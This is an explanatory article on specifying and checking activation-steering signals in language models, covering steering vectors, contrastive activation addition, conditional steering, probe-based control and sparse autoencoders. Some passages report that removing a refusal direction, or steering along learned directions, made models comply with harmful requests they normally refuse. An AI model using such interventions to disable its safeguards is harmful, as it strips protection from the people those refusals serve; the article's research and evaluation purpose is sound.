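# Specifying and Checking Control Signals in Learned Neural Networks

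## What a control signal is and what its specification must say

A control signal is an intervention that people specify and impose on a trained neural network to change its behavior. It is not part of what the network learned. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, the most common control signal is a list of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal activity while the model produces an answer. A control signal can also be a switch on one part of the network, or a hand-written rule that takes its inputs from a learned predictor. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training that changes the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Adding a list of numbers to the model's activity does not change the weights, and the developer can adjust the list's strength or remove it between answers.

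Interest in such signals comes partly from a regularity in word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite a 2013 finding that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. By 2023 researchers were adding such directions to the activity of large language models to change sentiment or truthfulness.

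### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there for a given input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token has one running vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

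As a two-dimensional example of steering, suppose the residual stream at some token is (3, 1) and politeness corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation lies 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 units along that direction. Adding twice the direction gives (4.2, 2.6), which lies 4.6 units along it. A direction that a developer adds, scales or removes in this way is a steering vector, also called a control vector.

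The cosine of two directions measures how nearly they point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If formality corresponded to (1, 0), its cosine with politeness would be 0.6, so the push of 2 units towards politeness would also move the activation 1.2 units towards formality. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more concepts than dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, which cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a push on one moves at least one of the others.

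Real models have far more dimensions, so almost any two random directions in them are nearly perpendicular. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), random directions at one layer all had cosines with the steering vector below 0.03 in absolute value. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent. It is also a poor predictor of side effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviours in four models and found that the geometry of the directions predicted only modestly how much steering one behaviour changed another.

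*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that after a vector is added to the residual stream, the layers above compute non-linear functions of the shifted stream, so their own contributions change too. No simple formula gives the final effect from the vector alone, so it has to be measured by running the model. A common measure of the size of the change is the KL divergence, which does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the steered and unsteered probability of each possible next token, then average these logarithms, weighting by the steered probabilities. If steering moves a model from 90% "yes" and 10% "no" to 50% each, the KL divergence is 0.51 (in natural logarithms). If nothing changes, it is 0.

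### The addressing problem

A control signal's address is the place where it acts, specified by a layer, a set of token positions, and a direction, feature or module. A module is a part of the network with a separate function, assigned by design or by training. In an ordinary program, the programmer names the variables and knows which one holds the temperature. Training a network adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, without anyone naming the variables, so the designer has to work with whatever internal coordinates result.

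The stream's coordinates are, in principle, arbitrary. Take the stream (3, 1) again, and suppose the next layer computes 2 × the first entry + 1 × the second, which is 7. Now rotate everything by a quarter turn. The stream becomes (−1, 3), the layer's weights become (−1, 2), and the result is still 7. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) state the general version in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If you transform the whole stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to compensate, the network computes the same function with completely different coordinates. They also found that some coordinates stand out in practice. In a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached unusually large values. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, because it treats each coordinate separately. Knowing that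 training favours a coordinate still doesn't tell us what that coordinate represents.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured this problem in nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, trained from different random starting points. For each of the other eight copies, McCann fitted the rotation that best aligned its activations with the first copy's. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Steering vectors built on the first copy did not work properly on the others, where they shifted the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as on the first. This is a single-author preprint on very small models, and a rotation did not account for every difference between the copies. Still, it seems safe to conclude that an address is specific to one trained model and that a developer who retrains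 has to find it again.

A designer may also be searching for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a property along a direction, identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The network did track the board, but in different terms from those the investigators started with. Other concepts do not lie along a line at all. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim "this concept is a direction" can be tested only once it specifies the model, the location, the definition of the concept and the dataset.

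### The six parts of a specification

Suppose a developer's chat model is sycophantic, meaning it agrees too readily with whatever users assert. The developer wants it to agree less often with false claims but still agree with true ones as often as it does now. A full specification of the signal has six parts, filled in here with illustrative thresholds.

| Part | Sycophancy example |
|---|---|
| Address | Residual stream after layer 8, at the tokens of the answer, along a direction from agreement to disagreement |
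| Trigger | The user states a factual claim and invites agreement |
| Dose | An added vector one tenth as long as the typical residual-stream vector at that layer |
| Target behaviour | Agreement with false claims falls by at least half |
| Protected properties | Agreement with true claims, and accuracy on general benchmarks, each fall by no more than 3 percentage points |
| Range of inputs | Science, history and everyday facts; casual and neutral wording; single questions and long conversations |

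The layer in an address matters a good deal. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got the largest effects at layer 8 and almost none at layer 24. Token positions matter too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compares steering at every position, at the prompt only and at the answer only, then repeats the test with the answer options in reverse order, to distinguish a drop in sycophancy from a mere reluctance to answer "Agree".

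The trigger condition in the table is broader than "the user's claim is false" because a developer with a reliable detector of falsehood would already have solved much of the problem. The signal is therefore also on for true claims, and the direction alone has to distinguish them from false ones.

Papers usually report the dose as a coefficient, the number that multiplies the steering vector. Coefficients do not compare across layers or models, because the residual stream itself differs in scale. Raj therefore reports the ratio

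$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r},$$

where $\alpha$ is the coefficient, $v$ the steering vector and $r$ the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. A vector of length 5 added to a stream of typical length 50 is a dose of 0.1.

The target behaviour must be defined carefully. A model that repeats a falsehood it cannot recognise is ignorant, and steering it towards disagreement would be the wrong remedy. To exclude such cases, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps a pair of claims only if a judge model answers "yes" to the true one and "no" to the false one. Within each pair, the user's pressure and the assistant's reply ("Yes, that's right.") are identical, and only the truth of the claim differs. Two inputs that differ in the concept of interest and in as little else as possible are called a contrast pair.

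A specification must name each protected property and set a numerical limit on how much it may degrade. Raj sets loss budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and raises the dose only as far as the budget allows. Signals that stayed within budget could still damage abilities outside those benchmarks. Guesswork is a bad way to choose which properties to protect, because *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the side effects of steering are systematic but highly asymmetric, so steering behaviour A may shift behaviour B a great deal even if steering B hardly shifts A.

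The specification must give the range of inputs over which the other five parts have to hold. Otherwise, a developer can satisfy them on one set of questions, in one wording, and claim success.

### How a signal can work and still break its specification

Buchan's experiment nearly tests the sycophancy specification. For each of 25 topics, a user in a casual chat between friends stated a position and asked the model whether it agreed, and did the same with the opposite position in a separate conversation. Buchan subtracted the average activations before agreeing answers from the average before disagreeing ones, and added the resulting vector while the model generated replies.

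On topics such as cats versus dogs, which are mostly matters of opinion, the unsteered model agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average. Steering cut that agreement by 89%. Because the specification concerns facts, testing only these topics would make the signal look more successful than it was. The unsteered model accepted plain falsehoods such as a flat Earth less than 6% of the time, so the vector had little to remove there. Steering cut agreement with true statements such as "the Earth is round" by 20%. For common misconceptions, it cut agreement by 24% on one side of the question and 20% on the other. The signal changed the output in the direction the developer asked for, but on factual claims it did roughly as much harm as good.

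The vector caused a larger loss of agreement with established facts under a neutral prompt with no friendly framing. Under that prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% before any steering, and the same vector at half the dose cut agreement with established facts from 100% to 70%. The equivalent loss under the casual prompt was 3 points. A developer who had tested only casual chats would have met the 3-point limit in the table and shipped a signal whose loss under the neutral prompt was ten times that limit.

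This result comes from one model and one simple method, and on a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the steering was too weak for a fair test. Two other papers report more encouraging results. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering with a direction for sycophantic agreement changed agreement with misinformation but left genuine agreement almost unchanged. However, only 6.2% of outputs on that dataset agreed with true claims before steering, so there was little genuine agreement to lose. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors built from personas such as a sceptic and a judge, and with those two the model gave the correct fact on all 16 probes, eight true claims and eight false. Sixteen probes are enough to rule out a model that contradicts everything, but too few to establish a 3-point limit. Selective steering may well be possible, but a drop in agreement with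 false claims is not enough on its own to show it.

### Four views on meeting a specification

Researchers differ on how to get a signal that meets its specification. The most common approach is to find the address after training, either by comparing activations on contrast pairs or by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Others would build the address in by training the network so that a chosen module holds a chosen function. A third proposal is to write the controller by hand, as a fixed "steering subsystem", and learn only the interface that translates the network's activations into the controller's inputs. A fourth group would leave the internals alone and control the model through prompts and fine-tuning. They can cite *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which prompting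 beat every tested steering method on instruction following and on success in follow-up turns, across three models.

The disagreement is largely about questions that experiments can answer. One is whether the effect depends on the chosen address or whether any push of the same size would produce it. On a subset of Buchan's items, a random direction produced a gap of only 7 points between the drops in sycophantic and factual agreement, while the real direction had produced a gap of 75 points on the full comparison. The choice of direction therefore mattered. A separate question is whether the direction represented the concept it was named for, and it turned out to represent agreement in general.

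A specification must also address two questions that apply to prompts and fine-tuning as well. These are reliability, the degree to which a signal has its intended effect on each input and not only on average, and specificity, the degree to which it changes the target behaviour and nothing else. The last question, whether the model counteracts the signal, applies only to signals imposed from outside on a network that goes on computing. For instance, later layers may cancel the added vector, or the model may correct itself halfway through a steered answer.

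## Steering with directions found by comparing examples

A developer who finds a direction after training has to find it again after every retraining, so the approach makes sense only if the search takes little compute and data. In a study published in *Science* in February 2026, finding a concept in a language model and steering towards it took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). Anyone who can read and change the activations of an openly released model can use the method.

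The developer also chooses the concept in advance and specifies it with a set of examples that show it and a set that do not. Methods that search activations without labels return many patterns, and somebody has to look through them for the one they wanted. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, who co-led the study, compares this in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* to fishing for a single species with a big net when the right bait would do.

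### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

The simplest way to turn examples into a direction is the difference in means. Take the sycophancy signal again, which needs a direction from agreement to disagreement. The developer writes contrast pairs in which the same user message is followed once by a reply that disagrees and once by a reply that agrees. The developer then runs both texts through the model and records the residual stream at one layer, at the token that carries the answer. For $N$ pairs, Raj gives the steering vector at that layer as

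$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right),$$

where $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the disagreeing reply in pair $i$ and $h_i^{-}$ the activation for the agreeing one. Researchers call the whole procedure, from opposed answers to the added vector, contrastive activation addition (CAA).

With two pairs and a two-dimensional residual stream, there are four vectors to record.

| | Disagreeing reply | Agreeing reply | Difference |
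|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (6, 2) | (1, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 7) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (5, 4.5) | (1, 1.5) | (4, 3) |

The steering vector is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the direction with length 1 is (0.8, 0.6).

The two differences point in different directions because the replies in a pair also differ in wording and in whatever else the network represents at that token. Averaging over hundreds of pairs tends to cancel random differences, but it keeps consistent ones, including any the developer did not intend. If the disagreeing replies are always more formal, the vector will contain formality too, however many pairs there are. Raj used from 204 pairs for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) to 900 each for sycophancy and hallucination (the invention of facts).

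The developer computes one such vector at every layer and then has to choose which layer to use. Raj, for example, first rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length within each layer, so that a coefficient of 1 is an equally large push for each behaviour. Raj then tests every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1 and finds the one where the two settings differ most in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. Finally, Raj tries nine coefficients between −2 and 2 at each of the nine layers centred on that one, and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.

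The procedure requires choosing two token positions, one for recording and one for steering. Raj records at the answer and adds the vector from the start of the answer onward. Other researchers add it at every token of the text. The recording position matters more than almost anything else in the procedure.

### Adding, removing and fixing a component

A developer can use a direction $u$ of length 1 in three ways. The dot product $u \cdot h$ is the component of an activation $h$ along $u$.

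- Addition pushes every activation by the same amount: $h' = h + \alpha u$.
- Removal subtracts whatever component is there: $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$.
- Fixing sets the component to a chosen value $c$: $h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u$.

The example below applies them to the activations (1, 2) and (6, 2), using the direction (0.8, 0.6). The activations' components along this direction are 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 and 4.8 + 1.2 = 6.

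| Operation | From (1, 2), component 2 | From (6, 2), component 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 units | (3.4, 3.8), component 5 | (8.4, 3.8), component 9 |
| Remove the component | (−0.6, 0.8), component 0 | (1.2, −1.6), component 0 |
| Fix the component at 5 | (3.4, 3.8), component 5 | (5.2, 1.4), component 5 |

On (1, 2), adding 3 units and fixing the component at 5 give the same result, but on (6, 2) they move the activation in opposite directions. The activation at (6, 2) already looked like disagreement. Adding moves it well past both disagreeing examples, which have components of 6 and 7.4, while fixing pulls it back slightly. This makes fixing attractive when inputs vary a lot in how much of the concept they already contain. However, fixing erases that variation, so this direction no longer gives later layers any information about which inputs had more of the concept.

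Removal is a special case of fixing, with $c = 0$, and zero is not necessarily neutral. In the example, the agreeing replies have an average component of 1.7 and the disagreeing ones 6.7, so the midpoint is 4.2. An activation with a component of 0 is further towards agreement than the average agreeing reply. A developer who wants neutrality should fix the component at the midpoint, or at its average over ordinary text, and then check the behaviour.

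Removal suits cases where the model needs the component to do something, because it leaves activations that lack the component unchanged. However, the next layer can write the component back into the stream, so a developer who wants it gone throughout the model has to remove it after every layer.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

*Activation Addition* (Turner et al., 2023) made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. A single pair is quick to write, but the resulting vector also contains every unintended difference between the two prompts.

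In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li et al. (2023) tried to make a model's answers more truthful. They used labelled examples to train probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They then shifted the outputs of only the heads whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) extended the idea to honesty, morality, gender bias, memorisation and power-seeking. It treated detecting a concept in the activations and steering with it as two uses of the same representation.

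Rimsky and colleagues (2024) then averaged over many pairs of answers in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Raj later tested this method. Perhaps the boldest claim is the title of Arditi and colleagues' (2024) paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found the direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it made chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones, which disabled a trained behaviour that their developers cared about a great deal.

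### Recursive feature machines and 512 concepts

Refusal and sentiment are broad concepts with a large effect on the output, so they might be unusually easy to steer. The *Science* study tested a much wider range of 512 concepts in five classes: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons, for example), areas of expertise, moods, attachments to places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. The models included openly released versions of Llama and DeepSeek. UC San Diego reports that the team also steered in Chinese and Hindi, improved translation from Python to C++, and made models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude, but found that among the models it tested, "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable".

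*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes how the team finds a direction. They use a recursive feature machine (RFM) separately at each layer. The RFM learns to predict whether a prompt shows the concept, then identifies the directions in the activations that the prediction depends on.

1. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, and label it 1 if the prompt shows the concept and 0 if not.
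2. Fit a predictor that gives a new activation a label based on the labelled ones, with nearby examples counting more.
3. At each training example, calculate the gradient of the predictor, the direction in which a small change in the activation raises the predicted label fastest.
4. Combine the gradients into a matrix, $M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$, where $f$ is the predictor and $x_i$ the $i$-th of the $n$ activations.
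5. Use $M$ to redefine "nearby", so that differences along influential directions count more, and go back to step 2.

After a few rounds, the steering direction is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive on average. The method multiplies each gradient by itself because a non-linear predictor can slope one way at one example and the opposite way at the next. Suppose the gradients at two examples are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their average is (0, 1), which misses the first coordinate, to which the predictor is more sensitive. The matrix $M$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0). The eigenvector does not determine which way along that line the concept increases, so the method checks how the labels change along the line.

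The team then adds the direction, multiplied by a coefficient, to every token at nearly every layer.

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compared this more complex method with a difference in means. They reran the 512-concept benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B with five ways of finding the direction. Their examples were 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", each with a request for the model's thoughts. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". To score a concept, they asked the steered model five questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept.

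They also varied the recording position. Every prompt in Llama's chat format ends with the same four tokens, which start the assistant's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* study had recorded at the closing marker. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues instead used whichever of the four tokens had the highest attention to the extra sentence, meaning the one that drew the most information from it.

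| Way of finding the direction | Score, recording at the closing marker | Score, choosing the token at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 49.3% | 78.2% |
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Main direction of variation among the differences (PCA) | 40.9% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% |

The RFM scored highest with both tokens, but it beat the difference in means by only 7 points with the original token and 4 with the better one. Switching to the better token raised the RFM's score by 29 points and the score for the difference in means by 32. The effect varied by class. When the RFM used activations from the opening marker instead of the closing marker, the score for fears rose from 10.3% to 74.5%, while the score for moods fell from 99.0% to 72.5%. So a failure to steer towards a concept is weak evidence that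 the model has no usable direction for it, since the developer may have recorded at the wrong token.

The extra sentence affects some prompts more than others. Telling a model to play someone who is afraid of snakes changes its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than its answer to "What color is the sky?". Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replaced the label 1 with the measured attention to the extra sentence. This further change raised the RFM's score to 94.8%. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, it lowered the score from 83.0% to 72.5%, and with three times as many examples it scored less than a point higher than the label 1 did.

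Davarmanesh and colleagues describe the result on the small model as steering about 95% of concepts, which is generous in two ways. The score is an average over questions, so a concept that passes three of its five questions counts as 60%. More importantly, they tried several doses on each question and kept the best result. A concept could therefore score 100% even if no single dose worked on all five questions, whereas a specification has to state the dose beforehand. So 95% is better read as an upper limit on what these vectors can do than as a success rate at a fixed setting. The larger number of doses in the final experiment does not explain the improvement, though, because the older labels scored about 78% on average with either range of doses. The benchmark also scores only the target behaviour, not any protected properties.

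Raj tested far fewer behaviours but used a stricter design, choosing the layer and coefficient on one set of questions and then testing them unchanged on another. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, so the behaviours that responded well during tuning were nearly always the ones that responded well afterwards. Together, the two papers are reasonable evidence that directions from labelled examples cover a wide range of concepts and that their average effects carry over to new questions of the same kind, but not that they work on each individual input.

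### Why a direction that detects should also steer

The choice of method mattered more when Beaglehole and colleagues asked models to restate a Python program and steered them towards JavaScript. GPT-4o gave the RFM the best ratings overall. The two regression methods also beat the difference in means, and PCA produced no valid translations. The researchers ran 15 of the top-rated programs by hand. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the other needed one curly brace deleted. On translation between human languages, all five methods did about equally well.

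It is rather surprising that these directions can steer a model at all. An RFM or a regression is trained to tell two groups apart, and nothing guarantees that the direction that separates Python from JavaScript will also turn a Python program into the equivalent JavaScript. Beaglehole and colleagues raise this puzzle in their own work.

For example, suppose three English sentences have activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (6, 0), and their Chinese translations have (3, 1), (6, 1) and (9, 1). The second coordinate identifies the language perfectly, so a classifier will learn the direction (0, 1). Moving the English sentence at (3, 0) one unit in that direction gives (3, 1), which is the Chinese translation of the sentence at (0, 0). The difference in means is (6, 1) − (3, 0) = (3, 1), and adding it moves every English sentence to its own translation.

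In this example, the crude method finds the right direction, unlike the classifier. The Python experiment produced the opposite ranking, so real activations must have a more complicated layout than the example's. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. Until it is answered, a probe's accuracy cannot replace a steering test.

### Deciding when to steer

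A steering vector that is always on acts on every input, including those that need no correction. Conditional steering applies the vector only to selected inputs. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) use one direction to decide whether to steer and another to do the steering. To make a model refuse hate speech, for example, the developer finds the condition direction by comparing prompts that contain hate speech with prompts that do not, and the behaviour direction by comparing refusals with compliant answers. While the model reads a prompt, the controller measures how closely the model's activation lines up with the condition direction, and adds the behaviour vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. The test can also be reversed to steer when a prompt does not match the condition, for example to refuse everything that is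 not about legal advice.

Suppose the condition direction is (0, 1) and the threshold is a cosine of 0.8. A prompt with the activation (1, 3) has a cosine of 3/√10, or about 0.95, which switches the signal on. A prompt with the activation (3, 1) has a cosine of about 0.32, so the signal stays off and the model answers exactly as it would have without the controller. A trigger therefore helps with protected properties, because there are no side effects to measure on inputs where the signal stays off.

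The trigger also makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how rare the condition is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts meet the condition, and the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly fires on 4% of the rest. The controller then steers 45 prompts correctly and 38 wrongly. This is much better than wrongly steering all 950, as it would without a trigger, but nearly half of the steered prompts still don't meet the condition. The 5 missed prompts get no correction, and improving the behaviour vector would not change that.

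Detectors built from activations work much better on some tasks than on others. Beaglehole and colleagues combined readings from all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B into a single detector. On HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, it was right 93.8% of the time, against 65.2% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. On FAVA, which tests whether a passage contains any hallucination, it was right 68.4% of the time, too close to GPT-4o's 66.9% to be clearly better. A trigger built on the HaluEval detector could be useful, but one built on the FAVA detector would be wrong about nearly a third of passages.

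The same direction can sometimes be used for both detection and steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested this on 11 tasks by measuring how far the activation at a prompt's last token lay along a steering direction, then training a simple linear detector on that number. RFM directions were reliable for detection and strong for steering. Directions learned by fine-tuning also steered well but were less useful for detection. But the concept to detect is often different from the behaviour to change, as with hate speech and refusal, and then the developer needs two directions.

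### Letting a reading set the dose

A trigger switches steering on or off at a fixed strength. A developer might prefer to steer harder when the activation is far from where it should be and hardly at all when it is close. That only makes sense if the output changes gradually with steering strength, and there is some evidence that it can. Beaglehole and colleagues trained an RFM on appliance reviews with ratings from 1 to 5, then asked two models to review average versions of 100 items. As they changed the steering coefficient, the average rating moved through the whole range, with mildly positive and mildly negative reviews between the extremes.

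*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (2024), by Cheng and colleagues, turns this idea into a feedback controller. It starts with a linear probe that reads the probability of some unwanted property, such as toxicity, from the activation. The probe computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and converts it into a probability. The developer sets the highest acceptable probability $p$, which corresponds to a score of $\tau = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The smallest change to the activation that respects the limit is then

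$$h' = h - \max\left(0,\ \frac{w \cdot h + b - \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right) w.$$

Suppose $w$ is (3, 4), $b$ is 0 and the limit is 50%, which makes $\tau$ equal to 0. The activation (1, 0.5) has a score of 5, so the probe gives a 99.3% probability of toxicity. The formula subtracts 5/25 of $w$, or (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.4, −0.3), with a score of 0 and a probability of exactly 50%. An activation with a score of −1 has a probability of 27%, which is within the limit, so the controller leaves it unchanged. When a score exceeds $\tau$, the controller lowers the activation's component along $w$ just enough to bring the score down to $\tau$, so the probe determines both whether to steer and by how much.

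The method guarantees that, after the intervention, the probe's reading at that layer does not exceed the limit. This follows from the algebra and would hold even if $w$ were a list of random numbers. The guarantee applies only to the reading, which the controller sets directly. It does not cover the text the model then writes, because that depends on what later layers do with the changed activation. If toxic text also depends on something the probe does not measure, the reading can fall to 50% while the text stays as toxic as before. The probe may also be less accurate on steered activations than on ordinary ones, because it was trained on unsteered activations.

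The developer has to show separately that the probe's reading tracks the behaviour, by evaluating the output with something other than the probe, such as human raters or a separate classifier that reads only the text. Feedback is still useful because adjusting the steering strength to the probe's reading avoids large pushes where none are needed.

### When there is nothing to compare

The steering direction, the condition direction and the probe all come from labelled examples. These are easy to produce for sycophancy, because anyone can write a reply that agrees and one that disagrees. They are harder to get for behaviours that a developer suspects but has never seen. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes contrastive activation addition as simple, efficient and effective when contrast data exist, then considers a model that behaves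 well on almost every input and harmfully on a few. If nobody knows which inputs those are, nobody can collect activations from the harmful side. A developer could write out the harmful behaviour by hand, but the recorded activations would then show how the network represents somebody else's text, which may differ from what is active when the network produces such behaviour unprompted.

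## Steering with learned feature dictionaries and trained interventions

A developer can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network's activations over ordinary text, without labels or contrast pairs. The SAE learns a long list of directions, some of which may correspond to concepts that nobody thought to write examples for. A trained intervention needs examples only of the output the developer wants, and training adjusts the intervention until the model produces that output.

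Directions from an SAE describe the network's activations well, but steering with them may have little useful effect on its output. A trained intervention is optimized to produce the intended effect, so it usually does, but its direction may not have represented anything in the network before the intervention was trained.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

SAEs rest on the assumption that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, but uses only a few of them at any one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, converts an activation $x$ into a value for each feature in the dictionary:

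$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from a fixed offset $b$ and one direction $d_i$ per feature:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training chooses all these weights, offsets and directions to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions very long.

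Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single-feature reconstruction because its penalty is lower.

Some newer SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of the total size of their values. The SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also give each feature its own threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. In the example, the activation (3, 0) has a component of 1.8 along the third direction, although the first direction describes it perfectly. A threshold of 2 removes this false reading and leaves the 5 unchanged, whereas an offset of −2 in the original encoder would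 remove it but also reduce the 5 to 3.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Adding features had diminishing returns, since 65% of those in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Even a huge dictionary may therefore lack the particular concept a developer wants.

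### From activating text to a label

The features come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts on which it fires (has a value above zero) most strongly and looking for what they have in common. For one feature in the largest dictionary, nearly all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 pieces of activating text from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Texts that activated the feature strongly matched the label well, but those that activated it weakly were less specific and included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks.

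The ratings show whether the concept is present when the feature fires, but not whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. The second is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature fired strongly each time.

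Labelling a feature often takes several rounds of testing. One feature fired on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelt as "rihgt". It fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. Further tests ruled out a general typo feature, because it fired on a division by zero but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. The researchers labelled it a feature for errors in code, while noting that other features probably cover other kinds of error.

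### Clamping a feature and adding it

To steer with a feature, the developer can clamp it, which means replacing its value with a chosen number $c$ and running the decoder. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the developer also adds back the error $x - \hat{x}$. Otherwise, the intervention would delete everything the SAE had failed to describe, on top of the intended change. With the error restored, nearly all the terms cancel:

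$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i.$$

So clamping adds the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by the chosen value minus the current one. This resembles fixing a component, except that the current value comes from the encoder instead of a dot product. If the third feature in the example has the value 5 and the developer clamps it to 10, (3, 4) becomes (6, 8). The developer can also skip the encoder and add $\alpha d_i$ to every activation, as with any other steering vector.

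The natural unit for steering strength is the feature's maximum value over a large body of text. When the code-error feature was set to 3 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet predicted an error message for correct code. At −5 times the maximum, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. Both results are good evidence for the feature's label, because the researchers chose the label from texts that activate the feature and then tested it by steering the feature and observing how the output changed.

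### Golden Gate Claude and the evaluation that followed

Setting the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of this model online for 24 hours. According to *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), this version would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

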